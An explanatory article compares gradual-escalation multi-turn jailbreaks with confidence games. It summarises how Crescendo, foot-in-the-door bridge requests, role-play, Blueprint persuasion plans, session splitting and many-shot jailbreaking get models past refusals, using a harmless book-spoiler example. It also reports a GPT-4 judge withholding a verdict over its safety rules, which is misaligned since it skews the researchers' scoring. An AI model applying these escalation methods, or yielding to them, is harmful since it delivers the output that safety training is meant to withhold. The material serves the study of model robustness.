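# Gradual escalation in multi-turn jailbreaks and in confidence games

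## What are a confidence game and a multi-turn jailbreak?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to produce output that its safety training should prevent. It can be a single message or a whole conversation, which is called a multi-turn jailbreak. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts the conversation with harmless requests and moves towards the harmful one in small steps. Such conversations remind many readers of the confidence game, a much older fraud in which a swindler spends days or weeks winning someone's trust and then takes their savings.

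The similarity between confidence games and multi-turn jailbreaks suggests some explanations for why gradual escalation works. Someone who has said yes four times finds it awkward to say no the fifth time, because people tend to act in line with what they have already said or done (consistency pressure). They may also have come to trust the person asking, or be excited or frightened. They may feel they have put in too much to stop now, although money or effort they can't recover (a sunk cost) should not affect their next decision. Whether any of this applies to a program that predicts text is hard to judge without a plain account of how confidence games and jailbreaks work.

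### How a confidence game runs

A confidence game, or con, is a fraud in stages, in which a con artist first wins the trust of the victim, called the mark, and then gets the mark to hand over something of value willingly. This willingness separates a con from theft. In *The Big Con*, the classic study of the trade, Maurer (1940) even says that the confidence man is "really not a thief at all", since the victim pushes the money into his hands. In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1952) distinguishes the con from white-collar crime. He writes that an embezzler abuses a position of trust that he once filled honestly, whereas a con artist builds up a social relationship just to abuse it.

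A short con takes whatever the mark has in his pockets, while a big con sends him home to clean out his bank account, sell his bonds and mortgage his ranch, in the words of Patterson Smith's *The Literature of Fraud and Swindling*. Big cons flourished in the United States from about 1900 until the Depression. They depended on the "big store", a fake brokerage or gambling club in which everyone except the mark was acting. Maurer traces the idea to Ben Marks, a card sharp who worked in Cheyenne, Wyoming, after the railway arrived in 1867. He filled a shop window with bargains at a dollar each and ran rigged card games inside.

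Maurer was a linguist who came to the subject through criminal slang and got his material by talking to working con men. He lists ten steps, each with its trade name:

1. Find a well-off victim and look into his affairs (putting the mark up).
2. Win his confidence (playing the con).
3. Bring him to a second swindler, the insideman (roping).
4. Have the insideman explain a dishonest way to make a lot of money (telling the tale).
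5. Let the mark make a good profit (the convincer).
6. Find out exactly how much he can put in (the breakdown).
7. Send him home to fetch it (the send).
8. Take it from him in the big store (the touch).
9. Get rid of him quietly (the blow-off).
10. Keep the law away (the fix).

Edward H. Smith had listed six steps in *Confessions of a Confidence Man* (1923): foundation work, the approach, the build-up, the pay-off or convincer, the "hurrah" and the "in-and-in". The first four correspond roughly to the first half of Maurer's list. The hurrah is a sudden crisis, staged to make the mark decide at once. In the in-and-in, an accomplice who poses as an outsider puts his own money into the scheme beside the mark's. Smith acknowledged that con artists might skip, combine or reorder steps, so neither list is a fixed script. Maurer's list also covers what happens to the mark and the police after the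 con artists take the money, which Smith's leaves out.

Both lists describe the trade from the swindlers' side. Maurer says he changed names and moved episodes from one person to another to protect his informants. Luc Sante reports in his introduction to a later edition of Maurer's book that Maurer asked in his will for his whole archive to be destroyed, so nobody can go back to the interviews. The steps are good evidence of how con men understood their work, but much weaker evidence of what the marks were thinking.

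One mark, J. Frank Norfleet, left his own account of the con in *Norfleet* (1924). He was a cattle rancher from the Texas Panhandle who came to Dallas in November 1919 to sell land. Amy Reading, who wrote a book on the case, describes it stage by stage in *When swindlers worked the Big Con on stock investors* (West Hawaii Today, 2013).

The gang wanted a rich out-of-towner who knew little about finance, and Norfleet, standing in a hotel lobby with his trousers tucked into his cowboy boots, seemed to fit. A stranger to the city has money or can get it, and has nobody nearby to ask for advice. *Anatomy Of A Con* uses a gang member's testimony to reconstruct the fake stock exchange that Lou Blonger's gang ran in Denver. It adds that this gang left residents alone because they might have political friends.

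The swindlers next worked to gain Norfleet's trust. A man named Hamlin showed interest in mules Norfleet was selling and introduced him to Spencer, supposedly a buyer for a land company. The two wined and dined him for several days. Then, sitting down in another hotel's lobby, Norfleet felt a wallet against his thigh. It held cash, a cipher card and papers in the name of J. B. Stetson, who turned out to be a guest upstairs. By Norfleet's account, the man who opened the door said curtly that he had lost nothing and shut it, but a moment later came after them in alarm. He offered them each a $100 reward. Norfleet refused and was surprised that Spencer accepted.

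"Stetson" was Joe Furey, the leader of the gang. Because of the wallet, Norfleet went to Furey's door himself, and he read the evidence of Furey's standing in papers he believed he had found by chance. The sociologist Kieran Healy, in *Cooling the Mark Out*, observes that cons often exploit the tools people use to decide whether someone is trustworthy, and Norfleet was using those tools sensibly.

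Furey now told the tale. He said he traded on the local exchange with advance word from a syndicate big enough to move prices. Since Norfleet would not accept the $100, Furey offered to invest it for him and give him the profit. Furey left for the brokerage and came back with $800.

The $800 was the convincer, a small early win that the con artist allows so that the mark will believe the scheme works and risk more. Convincers often come in rising amounts. In the Denver game, the mark watched $10 become $20, then carried $500 to the counter himself and collected $1,000. He then saw the clerk count out what looked like about $60,000, most of it paper between real notes. Maurer describes a variant used in rigged prize fights around 1900, in which an accomplice slipped the mark several hundred dollars of a supposed millionaire's money to start betting with. The con men said that this "tightened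 up" the mark and made him ready to go home for his own money.

Norfleet nearly got away at this stage. When Furey showed him round the exchange, an official turned him out because he was not a member, and Norfleet told the others that he wanted to drop out. The gang responded by asking less of him. Spencer said he would place all the orders himself, and Furey asked only to invest the $800 that Norfleet had already won. *Norfleet* records that he agreed.

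Over the following days the paper profits rose to $28,000. Then a man who claimed to be the secretary of the exchange burst into the room. He said that Norfleet had been speculating without membership and that the exchange would have to seize the winnings unless he could put up the deposit it required of members. This crisis matches the stage Smith called the hurrah. Furey and Spencer gently found out that Norfleet could raise $20,000 in cash. Spencer travelled home with him, and Mrs Norfleet gave Spencer a meal while her husband saw his banker.

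All the preparation had been for this large stake. By the time anyone asked Norfleet for real money, he thought he was rescuing $28,000 that already belonged to him. In *The Confidence Game*, a psychologist's study of such frauds, Konnikova (2016) puts the emotional groundwork first and the arguments second, and holds that marks who have come this far mostly persuade themselves. Her account fits Norfleet, though he had so far spent only time. He was held by an imaginary gain, and had no sunk cost in the strict sense until later. Scientific American's *The Confidence Game*, a review of Konnikova's book, says that the same man swindled him twice, and Texas Standard's *Norfleet the Texas Rancher Who Kept on Coming* puts his total loss at $45,000, with debts of $90,000. If he lost $20,000 in the first round, he lost about $25,000 in the second.

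The money vanished from under his arm, and he understood what had happened only when Furey failed to appear at a hotel the next morning. The next step should have been to calm the mark. West Hawaii Today treats "blowing off" and "cooling out" as one act, but Goffman defines the blow-off as the swindlers' departure and cooling the mark out as an extra phase that they add when he seems likely to make trouble. One of the gang stays behind, consoles him, and offers "instruction in the philosophy of taking a loss". This protects the gang's business, because an angry mark goes to the police or warns other people.

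Goffman also explains why the mark needs consoling for more than the lost money. By investing in the scheme, he has committed himself to the belief that he is shrewd. The loss proves him wrong, and the cooler has to give him another way to think of himself. Shame and the law both help the swindlers, since a mark who complains must admit that he meant to profit from something crooked. Con men and police officers told Maurer that roughly nine victims in ten never reported the crime. Norfleet, by contrast, chased five confidence men for 30,000 miles, according to the subtitle of his book.

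### What a chat model does with a conversation

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

A chat service turns this into a conversation by bookkeeping. When the user sends a third message, the software joins everything so far into one long text, with markers to show who wrote which part, and the model continues that text. Write s for the operator's standing instructions, u for the user's messages and a for the model's replies. The third reply then comes from the distribution

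P(a₃ | s, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃).

Developers set the model's internal numbers during training, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. Apart from the randomness in picking tokens, everything else that the third reply depends on is in the text to the right of the bar. That text includes the conversation history, which the model processes again each time it answers. An ordinary chat model carries nothing else from one turn to the next. Products that advertise a memory usually rely on software that saves notes about the user and pastes them into the text. Servers may also store intermediate calculations from earlier turns to save time, but these add no information that the text did not already contain.

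Someone attacking a chat model has options that no con artist has. A mark remembers a clumsy approach, but on some services a chat user who meets a refusal can go back, edit the question and resend it, which removes the refusal from the history. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, the Microsoft paper that introduced the multi-turn attack Crescendo, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) used this backtracking in most of their manual tests. They also mention an earlier attack that put invented exchanges between user and model into the history, where the model has no separate record to check them against.

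A model trained only to predict text will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, typically on example conversations and on ratings of its answers by people or other models, to make helpful replies more probable and harmful ones less so. Part of this work, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse certain requests, which means declining the task and perhaps giving a reason. A refusal is also predicted text. Safety training makes it more probable in contexts that resemble the training cases, but the knowledge needed for the harmful answer can remain in the model. Russinovich and colleagues describe jailbreaks as attempts to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do, where "willing" need only mean "likely to produce".

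### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

A single-turn jailbreak uses only one message. Some of these attacks add a string of characters, found by automated search, that makes the model less likely to refuse. The search usually requires access to the model's internals. Others are ordinary prose, such as the widely shared "Do Anything Now" prompts, which instruct the model to ignore its rules. Russinovich and colleagues point out that both kinds often contain recognisably malicious text, which defenders can filter for once they have seen it.

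A multi-turn jailbreak spreads over several exchanges, and each later message relies on earlier ones. For example, the message "make that part longer" has no harmful content of its own because its meaning depends on the conversation so far, so a filter that checks one message at a time may miss it. Many-shot jailbreaking is not multi-turn, however long the prompt is. The attacker fills one prompt with many invented examples of an assistant complying, then adds the real request. The text may look like a long conversation, but the user has sent only one message and the model has answered once.

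Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having produced the forbidden output. Some researchers count every attempt separately, while others count a task as broken if any of several attempts worked, which produces much higher figures. For example, if an attack succeeds one time in five and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. In their hand-run tests, Russinovich and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked within four attempts.

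Whether a jailbreak succeeded also depends on what counts as the target. In two of the manual tests on Google's Gemini, the model produced the forbidden text, but a separate filter on the service then caught it. The Crescendo paper marks both as successes, with an asterisk, because the result was confirmed on a version without the filter. That count is right for studying the model's safety training, but a company that wants to know what reached its users would count two failed attacks.

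The judge may be a person, a filter program or another language model. For their automated tests, Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to assess whether each output had done the task. It produced both false positives and false negatives. Its safety training caused some of the false negatives, in which GPT-4 wrote that the output completed the task but did not declare a success, on the ground that doing so would violate its safety rules. The researchers added a second GPT-4 pass to review the first verdict and its reasoning, which removed many of these false negatives but introduced some new errors, at a much lower rate. They also read the highest-scoring outputs themselves.

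As a further check, they ran two commercial content filters, from Google and Microsoft, which score text for categories such as hate speech and violence. These filters don't measure whether the model did what the attacker asked. A polite article full of medical falsehoods may fully meet the attacker's request and still score low for hate, so the task judge and the filter can give conflicting results without either being wrong. Human judges also have to decide whether to count half an answer, an answer with warnings, or confident instructions that would not work. Two papers can therefore report quite different success rates for the same attack on the same model, and comparisons between attacks are most meaningful when one judge has scored them all under the same limit on attempts.

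### Where the comparison came from

The Crescendo paper links its attack to human persuasion in a single sentence. Russinovich and colleagues write that the attack's incremental nature "mirrors" the foot-in-the-door tactic, in which someone makes a small request first so that a larger one is more likely to succeed. They present this as a similarity, and explain the attack itself by models' tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text that the models generated themselves.

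Foot-in-the-door is much narrower than a con, and its target gives something small before giving something large, whereas the target of a convincer receives something. Furey handed Norfleet $800 before asking him for any money, while a model in an escalating conversation supplies an answer at every turn and gets nothing that resembles a payment. The two techniques overlap because cons also contain small agreements, as when Norfleet carried back the wallet and left his winnings in the scheme. But extending the comparison from foot-in-the-door to the whole confidence game also requires counterparts for the trust, the early win, the crisis and the aftermath. The table lists the usual candidates, though every entry in its last column is a claim still to be tested.

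| Stage of the con | What it does to the mark | Supposed counterpart in a jailbreak (untested) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the mark | Finds someone with money and no one nearby to consult | The attacker picks a model and a subject that it will discuss in general terms |
| Winning trust | Makes the swindler seem honest and well connected | Harmless opening questions lead the model to treat the user as trustworthy |
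| The tale | Gives him a reason to take part | A storyline gives each request an innocent purpose |
| The convincer | Shows him that the scheme pays | Early harmless answers commit the model to further ones, through consistency pressure |
| The crisis (Smith's hurrah) | Rushes him into a decision | Urgency or distress in the user's messages works on the model as an emotion would |
| The large stake | Has him put in his savings to protect his supposed winnings | A long conversation acts as a sunk cost, and the model goes on to the harmful output |
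| Cooling the mark out | Keeps him from complaining | No obvious counterpart; the attacker can close the session |

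## How does a multi-turn jailbreak build up to a harmful request?

Almost every multi-turn jailbreak follows the same loop. The attacker sends a message, the model answers based on the whole conversation so far, and a judge decides whether the answer contains the forbidden material. If it doesn't, the attacker reads the answer and writes another message. Attacks differ in how they work toward the forbidden material. They may build on the model's own earlier answers, make a series of intermediate requests, invent a role or setting, or split the goal into parts that look innocent. The psychology of confidence games could partly explain most of these methods, but it hardly applies to splitting the goal.

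### The loop

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the loop formally. "SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a type of survey that organizes a research field. Their search, which ran to 10 August 2026, found 45 attack methods that met their definition. An attack must involve either at least two messages from the attacker, each with a reply, or several conversations with one goal. A single prompt containing a made-up dialogue does not count, so the survey excludes many-shot jailbreaking.

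For an attack that stays within one conversation, turn t has five steps. The sign "~" means "comes from the probability distribution".

1. σₜ ~ μ(· | σₜ₋₁, Hₜ₋₁)
2. qₜ ~ π(· | T, Hₜ₋₁, σₜ)
3. rₜ ~ V(· | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)
4. Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ together with (qₜ, rₜ)
5. Stop if J(rₜ, T) ≥ τ, or if t = N

T is the attacker's goal, the forbidden output, and H is the conversation history, which begins with any standing instructions from the operator. In step 1, the attacker uses a method μ to choose a strategy σ based on the previous strategy and the answers so far. In step 2, the attacker uses a method π to write a message q that suits the goal, the history and the strategy. In step 3, the target model V (for "victim") produces a reply r from the history and q, and step 4 adds q and r to the history. Finally, the judge J scores the reply against the goal. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold τ,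 and fails if no reply reaches it within N turns.

Step 3 is the earlier formula for a chat model's reply, with the previous messages gathered into H. V has no subscript t because the model stays the same throughout, so any effect of a slow build-up comes through H.

### A spoiler in four turns

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that is instructed not to reveal how a detective novel ends. If a reader asks outright who the murderer is, the chatbot declines, but a more patient reader could try to get the answer over four turns.

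The reader first asks about the book's main themes. The bot names inheritance, loyalty and guilt, and a judge who scores from 1 to 5 would give this answer a 1. The reader then asks which characters guilt affects most, and the bot discusses a niece and the family solicitor. It has revealed no secret, but the list of suspects has shrunk from a dozen to two.

In the third turn, the reader asks how those two characters change between the opening chapter and the last. The bot writes that the niece makes peace with her father and that the solicitor can no longer live with what he did. The judge might give this a 3, since it hints at the answer without stating it. Then the reader asks the bot to expand its last sentence into a paragraph. The paragraph explains what the solicitor did, so the judge gives it a 5 and the attack ends at t = 4.

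The fourth message mentions neither the murder nor the ending. It looks like an editing request, and its meaning depends on a sentence the bot wrote. The instruction not to reveal the ending is still in the conversation history, but several hundred words of literary discussion now follow it.

### Four kinds of attack

Li and colleagues sort the methods by the part of the loop through which the attacker organises the harmful goal.

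| Kind of attack | What the attacker organises | In the case of the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content of the messages, so that earlier turns make later ones look ordinary | Themes, then characters, then the last chapter |
| Strategy refinement | The plan, often revised after each answer | The reader drops the theme of guilt when it leads nowhere and asks about the will |
| Trajectory branching | Several versions of the conversation, which inform one another | The reader runs three chats and continues the one that gives most away |
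| Session splitting | The parts of the goal, in separate conversations | One chat about each character's last scene, pieced together afterwards |

A method can belong to more than one kind. Crescendo counts as both dialogue escalation and strategy refinement, because it escalates according to a plan that adapts to the model's answers. About forty of the 45 methods are labeled as dialogue escalation, and only three as session splitting. Classifying the borderline cases mostly depended on whether the attacker revised the plan during the conversation or finished it beforehand.

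Li and colleagues tested how much planning helps by running three versions of one attack system, X-Teaming. One followed a fixed plan, another adjusted its choices according to the scores it received, and the third used language-model agents to plan, test and rewrite. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o the success rates were 54, 64 and 82 per cent, and the order was the same on the three other models they tried. The versions differ in several ways, so the experiment does not show which change mattered, but it suggests that a flexible attacker does better than one following a script, as con men would have expected. Branching has no equivalent in a con, because Furey could not run three versions of the same week with Norfleet and continue with the best one.

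### Building on the model's own answers

In Crescendo, each message refers back to something the model has just written, such as an item on a list or a paragraph the attacker wants in a different tone. Because the model supplies the content, the attacker's own messages can contain almost nothing suspicious.

Russinovich and colleagues tested what each turn contributes by leaving some out. In their mild test case, the goal was to get a paragraph containing a swear word from LLaMA-2 70B, an open Meta model whose word probabilities they could read directly. The user asks for a short history of English profanity (A), then a history of one particular word (B), then a paragraph using "it" (C). The model usually began refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", and willing answers with "Sure", so they measured success by the probability of "Sure".

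Request B succeeded with a probability of 36.2 per cent on its own and 99.99 per cent after A. Request C succeeded with a probability of 17.3 per cent after B alone and 99.9 per cent after A and B together. Small agreements leading to a larger one do not seem to fully explain these increases. When the researchers changed C to name the word instead of saying "it", the probability fell below 1 per cent, although the history and the task were the same.

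That last figure is hard to explain by consistency pressure. Both versions of the final request follow the same two agreements, so any pressure to stay consistent with them should be the same in either case. The only difference is whether the user's own message contains the offending term. However, the figure comes from one short conversation with a 2023 model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

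The researchers also added the answer immediately before the final request to the history one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance rose as they added more of the answer, except where a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial. Leaving out the most influential sentence did not stop the rise, nor did leaving out the next most influential. The researchers attributed the effect to the accumulated text as a whole rather than to any single sentence.

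A tool called Crescendomation automates the attack for large-scale tests. GPT-4 writes the opening question, then reads each of the target's replies along with the judge's score and writes the next question. It also keeps a log of refused questions, which no longer appear in the target's history.

### Bridge requests

*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack named after the persuasion technique. A helper model turns the forbidden request into a series of requests that starts almost harmless and ends with the original. The attack sends them in order, moving to the next each time the target answers.

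When the target refuses, the attack deletes the refused request and checks the target's last answer. If that answer fully met its request, the step to the refused request was too large, so the helper writes a bridge request that falls between them. In the spoiler case, a question about what the solicitor regrets might bridge the questions of how he changes and what he did. If the last answer was vague or incomplete, the attack instead tells the target that its answer did not match the question and asks it to correct the mismatch. Weng and colleagues call this step Re-Align.

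Re-Align is the closest these attacks come to consistency pressure, because the message openly asks the model to stay consistent with the conversation. Its effect depended heavily on the model. Without it, success on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B fell from 98 to 63 per cent, but on the next version, LLaMA-3.1-8B, only from 92 to 91. Removing the bridges as well lowered success to 59 and 75 per cent respectively, so the plain ladder accounted for much of the attacks' success.

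The later steps mattered more than the opening ones. The attack still worked when the researchers removed the opening steps and kept the later ones, but it did much worse when they kept the opening steps and jumped from there to the final request. If the opening steps were winning trust, as the first days with Norfleet did, removing them should have hurt the attack more. Even at the first step, answers averaged 2.32 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, and the average reached 4.23 at the twelfth.

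Weng and colleagues attribute this to the foot-in-the-door effect and say that the model "self-corrupts", though they describe their analysis of the phenomenon as preliminary. Another of their experiments makes a literal reading of this explanation difficult. They took complete histories from successful attacks on one model and gave them to a different model. Histories from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, succeeded on 85 per cent of tasks against Mistral-7B, and histories from LLaMA-3.1 succeeded on 70 per cent against GPT-4o-mini. The receiving models had only processed a record of another model's agreements, presented as their own, and had not agreed to anything themselves.

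### Playing a part

Another approach is the role-play jailbreak, in which the attacker asks the model to play a character with no reason to refuse, or describes a situation in which the request would be normal. The reader in the spoiler example might ask the bot to speak as the solicitor writing a confession on the last page.

The helpful and harmless assistant is also a role, one of many characters whose speech a chat model could continue. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that this assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. If so, it would not be surprising for the model to slip out of character. The same paper cites a 2024 experiment by Li and others (a different group from the survey's) in which LLaMA-2-70B, chatting with itself,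 drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a change of role weakens refusals. They ran 1,100 pairs of a role and a harmful question, drawn from an existing collection, on three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time with the role, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent with the question alone. A single instruction set the role, so the difference shows the effect of role-play without gradual build-up.

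They then looked for the role in the models' activations, which are the numbers a network computes on the way to each word. Each model played 275 characters, from consultant and tutor to ghost and bard, while answering the same 240 questions, and the researchers averaged its activations for each character. They subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction v the Assistant Axis. If h is the list of activations for a reply, the dot product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how assistant-like the reply is, and a lower value means that the model has moved further from its usual character.

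When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the assistant end of the axis while it was writing, it gave harmful answers to the role-play prompts much less often. It usually still responded to the question, but in a harmless way.

Lu and colleagues tested whether models drift in ordinary conversation by having other AI systems play users who weren't attempting a jailbreak. The test included 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI.

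During this drift, the model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on where the model had been before. The content of the message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model ended up in its next reply, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved. If each message had moved the model a little further from its previous position, message content should have predicted the size of the move better. Lu and colleagues add that the latest message itself depends on the conversation so far, so the history still matters indirectly.

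An earlier turn can have a lasting effect when it gives the model a role to play. In a separate test on two-turn conversations, the model answered an unrelated question in character and then received a harmful one. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often its second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The demon character gave more harmful answers than the angel, even though both are about equally far from the assistant. Leaving the usual character makes harmful behaviour possible, and the new character affects how likely it is.

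### What a prepared setting adds

Some attacks prepare a background story that serves the same purpose as the con artist's tale. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, tried to separate the effect of such a story from that of the persuasion that goes with it. In their attack, Blueprint, a module specifies who the user is supposed to be, where and when the exchange takes place, and how the model should regard it, for instance as routine professional support. The user's identity stays the same for up to four turns while the supposed relationship develops. In the spoiler case, the reader might be a book-club host who has finished the novel and is preparing a discussion of the last chapter.

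The persuasion comes from a list of 18 factors that the researchers drew from social psychology. They fall into five families:

- making the task concrete and presenting the model as able to do it
- appeals to legitimacy and norms
- rapport
- pressure
- promises of gain

Each factor can be on or off in each of four turns, which makes 72 yes-or-no choices and 2⁷² possible plans. A search program tries some of these plans and concentrates on the ones that score well.

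The researchers then removed one part of the attack at a time and tested it on GLM-4.7, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Z.AI, with 80 harmful tasks. The full attack succeeded on 60 tasks (75.0 per cent), compared with 55 (68.8 per cent) without the prepared setting.

Five tasks out of 80 is a small difference. In a separate test of defences, the same paper gives 70.0 per cent for the attack on GLM-4.7 with no defence, so its two measurements of the undefended attack differ by almost as much. The setting may well help, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

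Two of the persuasion families made a clearer difference. Success fell by 18.8 points to 56.2 per cent without concrete task framing, and to 57.5 per cent without promises of gain. Removing either rapport or pressure, which one would expect to matter in a con, lowered success by 3.8 points. Removing the appeals to legitimacy raised it slightly. On this model, at least, turning the request into a definite piece of work helped more than making the person asking seem friendly, desperate or respectable.

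On two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, attacks that promised a gain in the first turn succeeded less often than attacks that did not. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural and not causal. The search program can also find substitutes when one family of factors is removed, so a small drop in success does not prove that the missing family was useless.

### Dividing the goal among sessions

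In session splitting, the attacker spreads the requests across separate conversations so that none of them shows a build-up. For example, a reader who wants the ending of a murder mystery opens a new chat for each major character and asks only about that character's last scene. None of the answers names the murderer, but the reader can work it out by comparing them.

Li and colleagues describe three published attacks that split a harmful request into pieces. In one, by Wahréus and others, the attacker splits a forbidden program into functions, requests each one separately, and assembles the code afterwards. Srivastav and Zhang assign the splitting, answering and combining to different AI agents. The third attack targets agents that use tools, and passes the pieces along in files.

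Consistency pressure can't explain why session splitting works, because each session starts with its own history, which contains none of the answers from the others. There is no earlier agreement to live up to, no relationship with the user and no effort already spent. The model answers each question because, taken alone, it is close to harmless, and the attacker then combines the answers. A con can't work this way because the swindlers need the same mark at every stage, from the hotel lobby to the bank. Li and colleagues analysed session splitting but didn't test it, because they found no implementation suitable for controlled experiments.

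### How often the attacks succeed

The best-known success rates come from tests on models that are now two or three years old. The rules for counting a success also differ, so the table gives the rule beside each figure.

| Attack and source | Target models | Success rate | How the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Crescendo, Russinovich and colleagues | GPT-4 | 56.2% of runs, 98% of tasks | Ten runs on each of 50 tasks; a task counts if any run works |
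| Automated Crescendo, Russinovich and colleagues | Gemini Pro | 82.6% of runs, 100% of tasks | The same |
| Foot-in-the-door, Weng and colleagues | Seven models from 2023 and 2024 | 94% and 91% on average, on two sets of tasks | Three attempts per task |
| Blueprint, Chen and colleagues | Six models from 2025 | 79.2% on average, from 42.5% to 100% | Top score of 5 needed; up to 24 candidate plans per task |
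| X-Teaming, Li and colleagues | Gemini-3.1-Flash, from 2026 | 27% to 47%, depending on the version | Score of at least 4 out of 5 |

A single run of the attack on GPT-4 worked only a little more than half the time, though people tend to remember the 98 per cent figure. Several other figures also need care. For GPT-4o, Weng and colleagues give 88 and 84 per cent in their results table but 93 and 90 per cent in the text. Li and colleagues got 71 per cent when they ran the published code on GPT-4o with a different helper model.

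Chen and colleagues report that Blueprint needs an average of 2.46 queries, but this excludes the conversations the program tried before selecting the final one. On GLM-4.7, it tried about nine candidate plans per task. An attacker who has to find the right plan during the attack would send many more queries.

Older attacks did much worse on the 2025 models. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Crescendo's success rate averaged 15.7 per cent across six models and was 10.0 per cent on GPT-5.1. Newer safety training may explain part of the drop from its 2024 results, but the tasks, the attacking model and the judge had also changed, and only a perfect score counted as a success. Blueprint succeeded on 58.8 per cent of tasks against GPT-5.1, so a model that resisted one multi-turn attack could still be vulnerable to another.

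In the comparison of planning methods, the fixed plan succeeded on 77 per cent of tasks against DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, and on 27 per cent against Gemini-3.1-Flash under the same rules. When the agents did the planning, the rates were 98 per cent against DeepSeek and 47 per cent against Gemini. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so the Gemini figures do not show how a 2026 flagship would perform.

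## Why do many in-context examples weaken refusals?

A multi-turn attack fills the conversation history with the model's own answers. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker invents the answers and sends them all in one message. A long enough series of these examples can stop the model refusing, even though it has had no earlier exchange with the user and has not complied with any request. The usual explanation is in-context learning, an ordinary ability that developers want language models to have.

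### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its internal numbers. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends on an English word, the model will usually add the French one without being told to translate. Researchers call each example a shot, and models generally do better at a task when given more shots.

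The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, limits how many examples a prompt can include. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models accepted 1,000,000 tokens or more, enough for hundreds of examples of an assistant answering questions it should refuse.

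In the spoiler case, the reader would write a long list of invented exchanges in which a chatbot gives away the endings of other novels. On the last line, the reader would ask who the murderer is in this novel.

### The 2024 experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues published the research behind the post, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the same year. They had a model without safety training write hundreds of questions and compliant answers. They shuffled these, laid them out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, added the real question, and sent everything as a single query. The method required programming access to the target model, because consumer apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

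"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all from 2022 or 2023, and used Claude 2.0 for most of the experiments. On requests involving violence, deception, discrimination or regulated goods, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers.

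The examples could work even when they covered different subjects from the real question. When that question involved deception, a mixture of examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone failed. The model seems to have picked up a general pattern of answering anything from the varied examples, but not from the narrow set.

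### The power law

To follow the effect closely, Anil and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, −ln P, where P is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The value is 0 when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. It shows whether an attack is gaining ground even while the attack almost never succeeds. Averaged over many questions, it followed a power law:

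−ln P(harmful answer | n examples) ≈ C·n⁻ᵃ + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, and a sets how fast the value falls as n grows. The value can't fall below K, however long the prompt. If K is 0, a graph of the logarithm of the value against the logarithm of n is a straight line, and C determines its intercept and a its slope.

With the invented numbers C = 4, a = 0.5 and K = 0, the negative log-probability of the harmful answer after one example is 4, so its probability is e⁻⁴, or about 2 per cent. With 16 examples, the negative log-probability falls to 4/√16 = 1 and the probability rises to 37 per cent. With 256 examples, they are 0.25 and 78 per cent. Halving the negative log-probability takes four times as many examples. If K were 0.5 instead of 0, the probability could never exceed 61 per cent.

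These numbers would work well for a one-word answer such as "yes". For an answer several paragraphs long, P is the probability of one exact wording, which is tiny even if the model is sure to comply in some wording. The researchers therefore also counted harmful responses.

A developer can try to block the attack by raising C or lowering a. The table continues the invented example and shows how the effects of these two changes differ.

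| Number of examples | Original (C = 4, a = 0.5) | C doubled to 8 | a halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 4,096 | 94% | 88% | 61% |

Doubling *C* protects well against short prompts, but the attacker can cancel the gain by using four times as many examples. Halving *a* has no effect with one example but a large effect with 4,096.

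Ordinary safety training raised C and left a almost unchanged, whether the model learned by imitating good answers or from ratings. Anil and colleagues then trained models on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, paired with harmless responses, and tested them on attacks of up to 30. C rose again and a stayed about the same. In the Claude 2.0 family, a tended to be higher for larger models, so attacks on them needed fewer examples.

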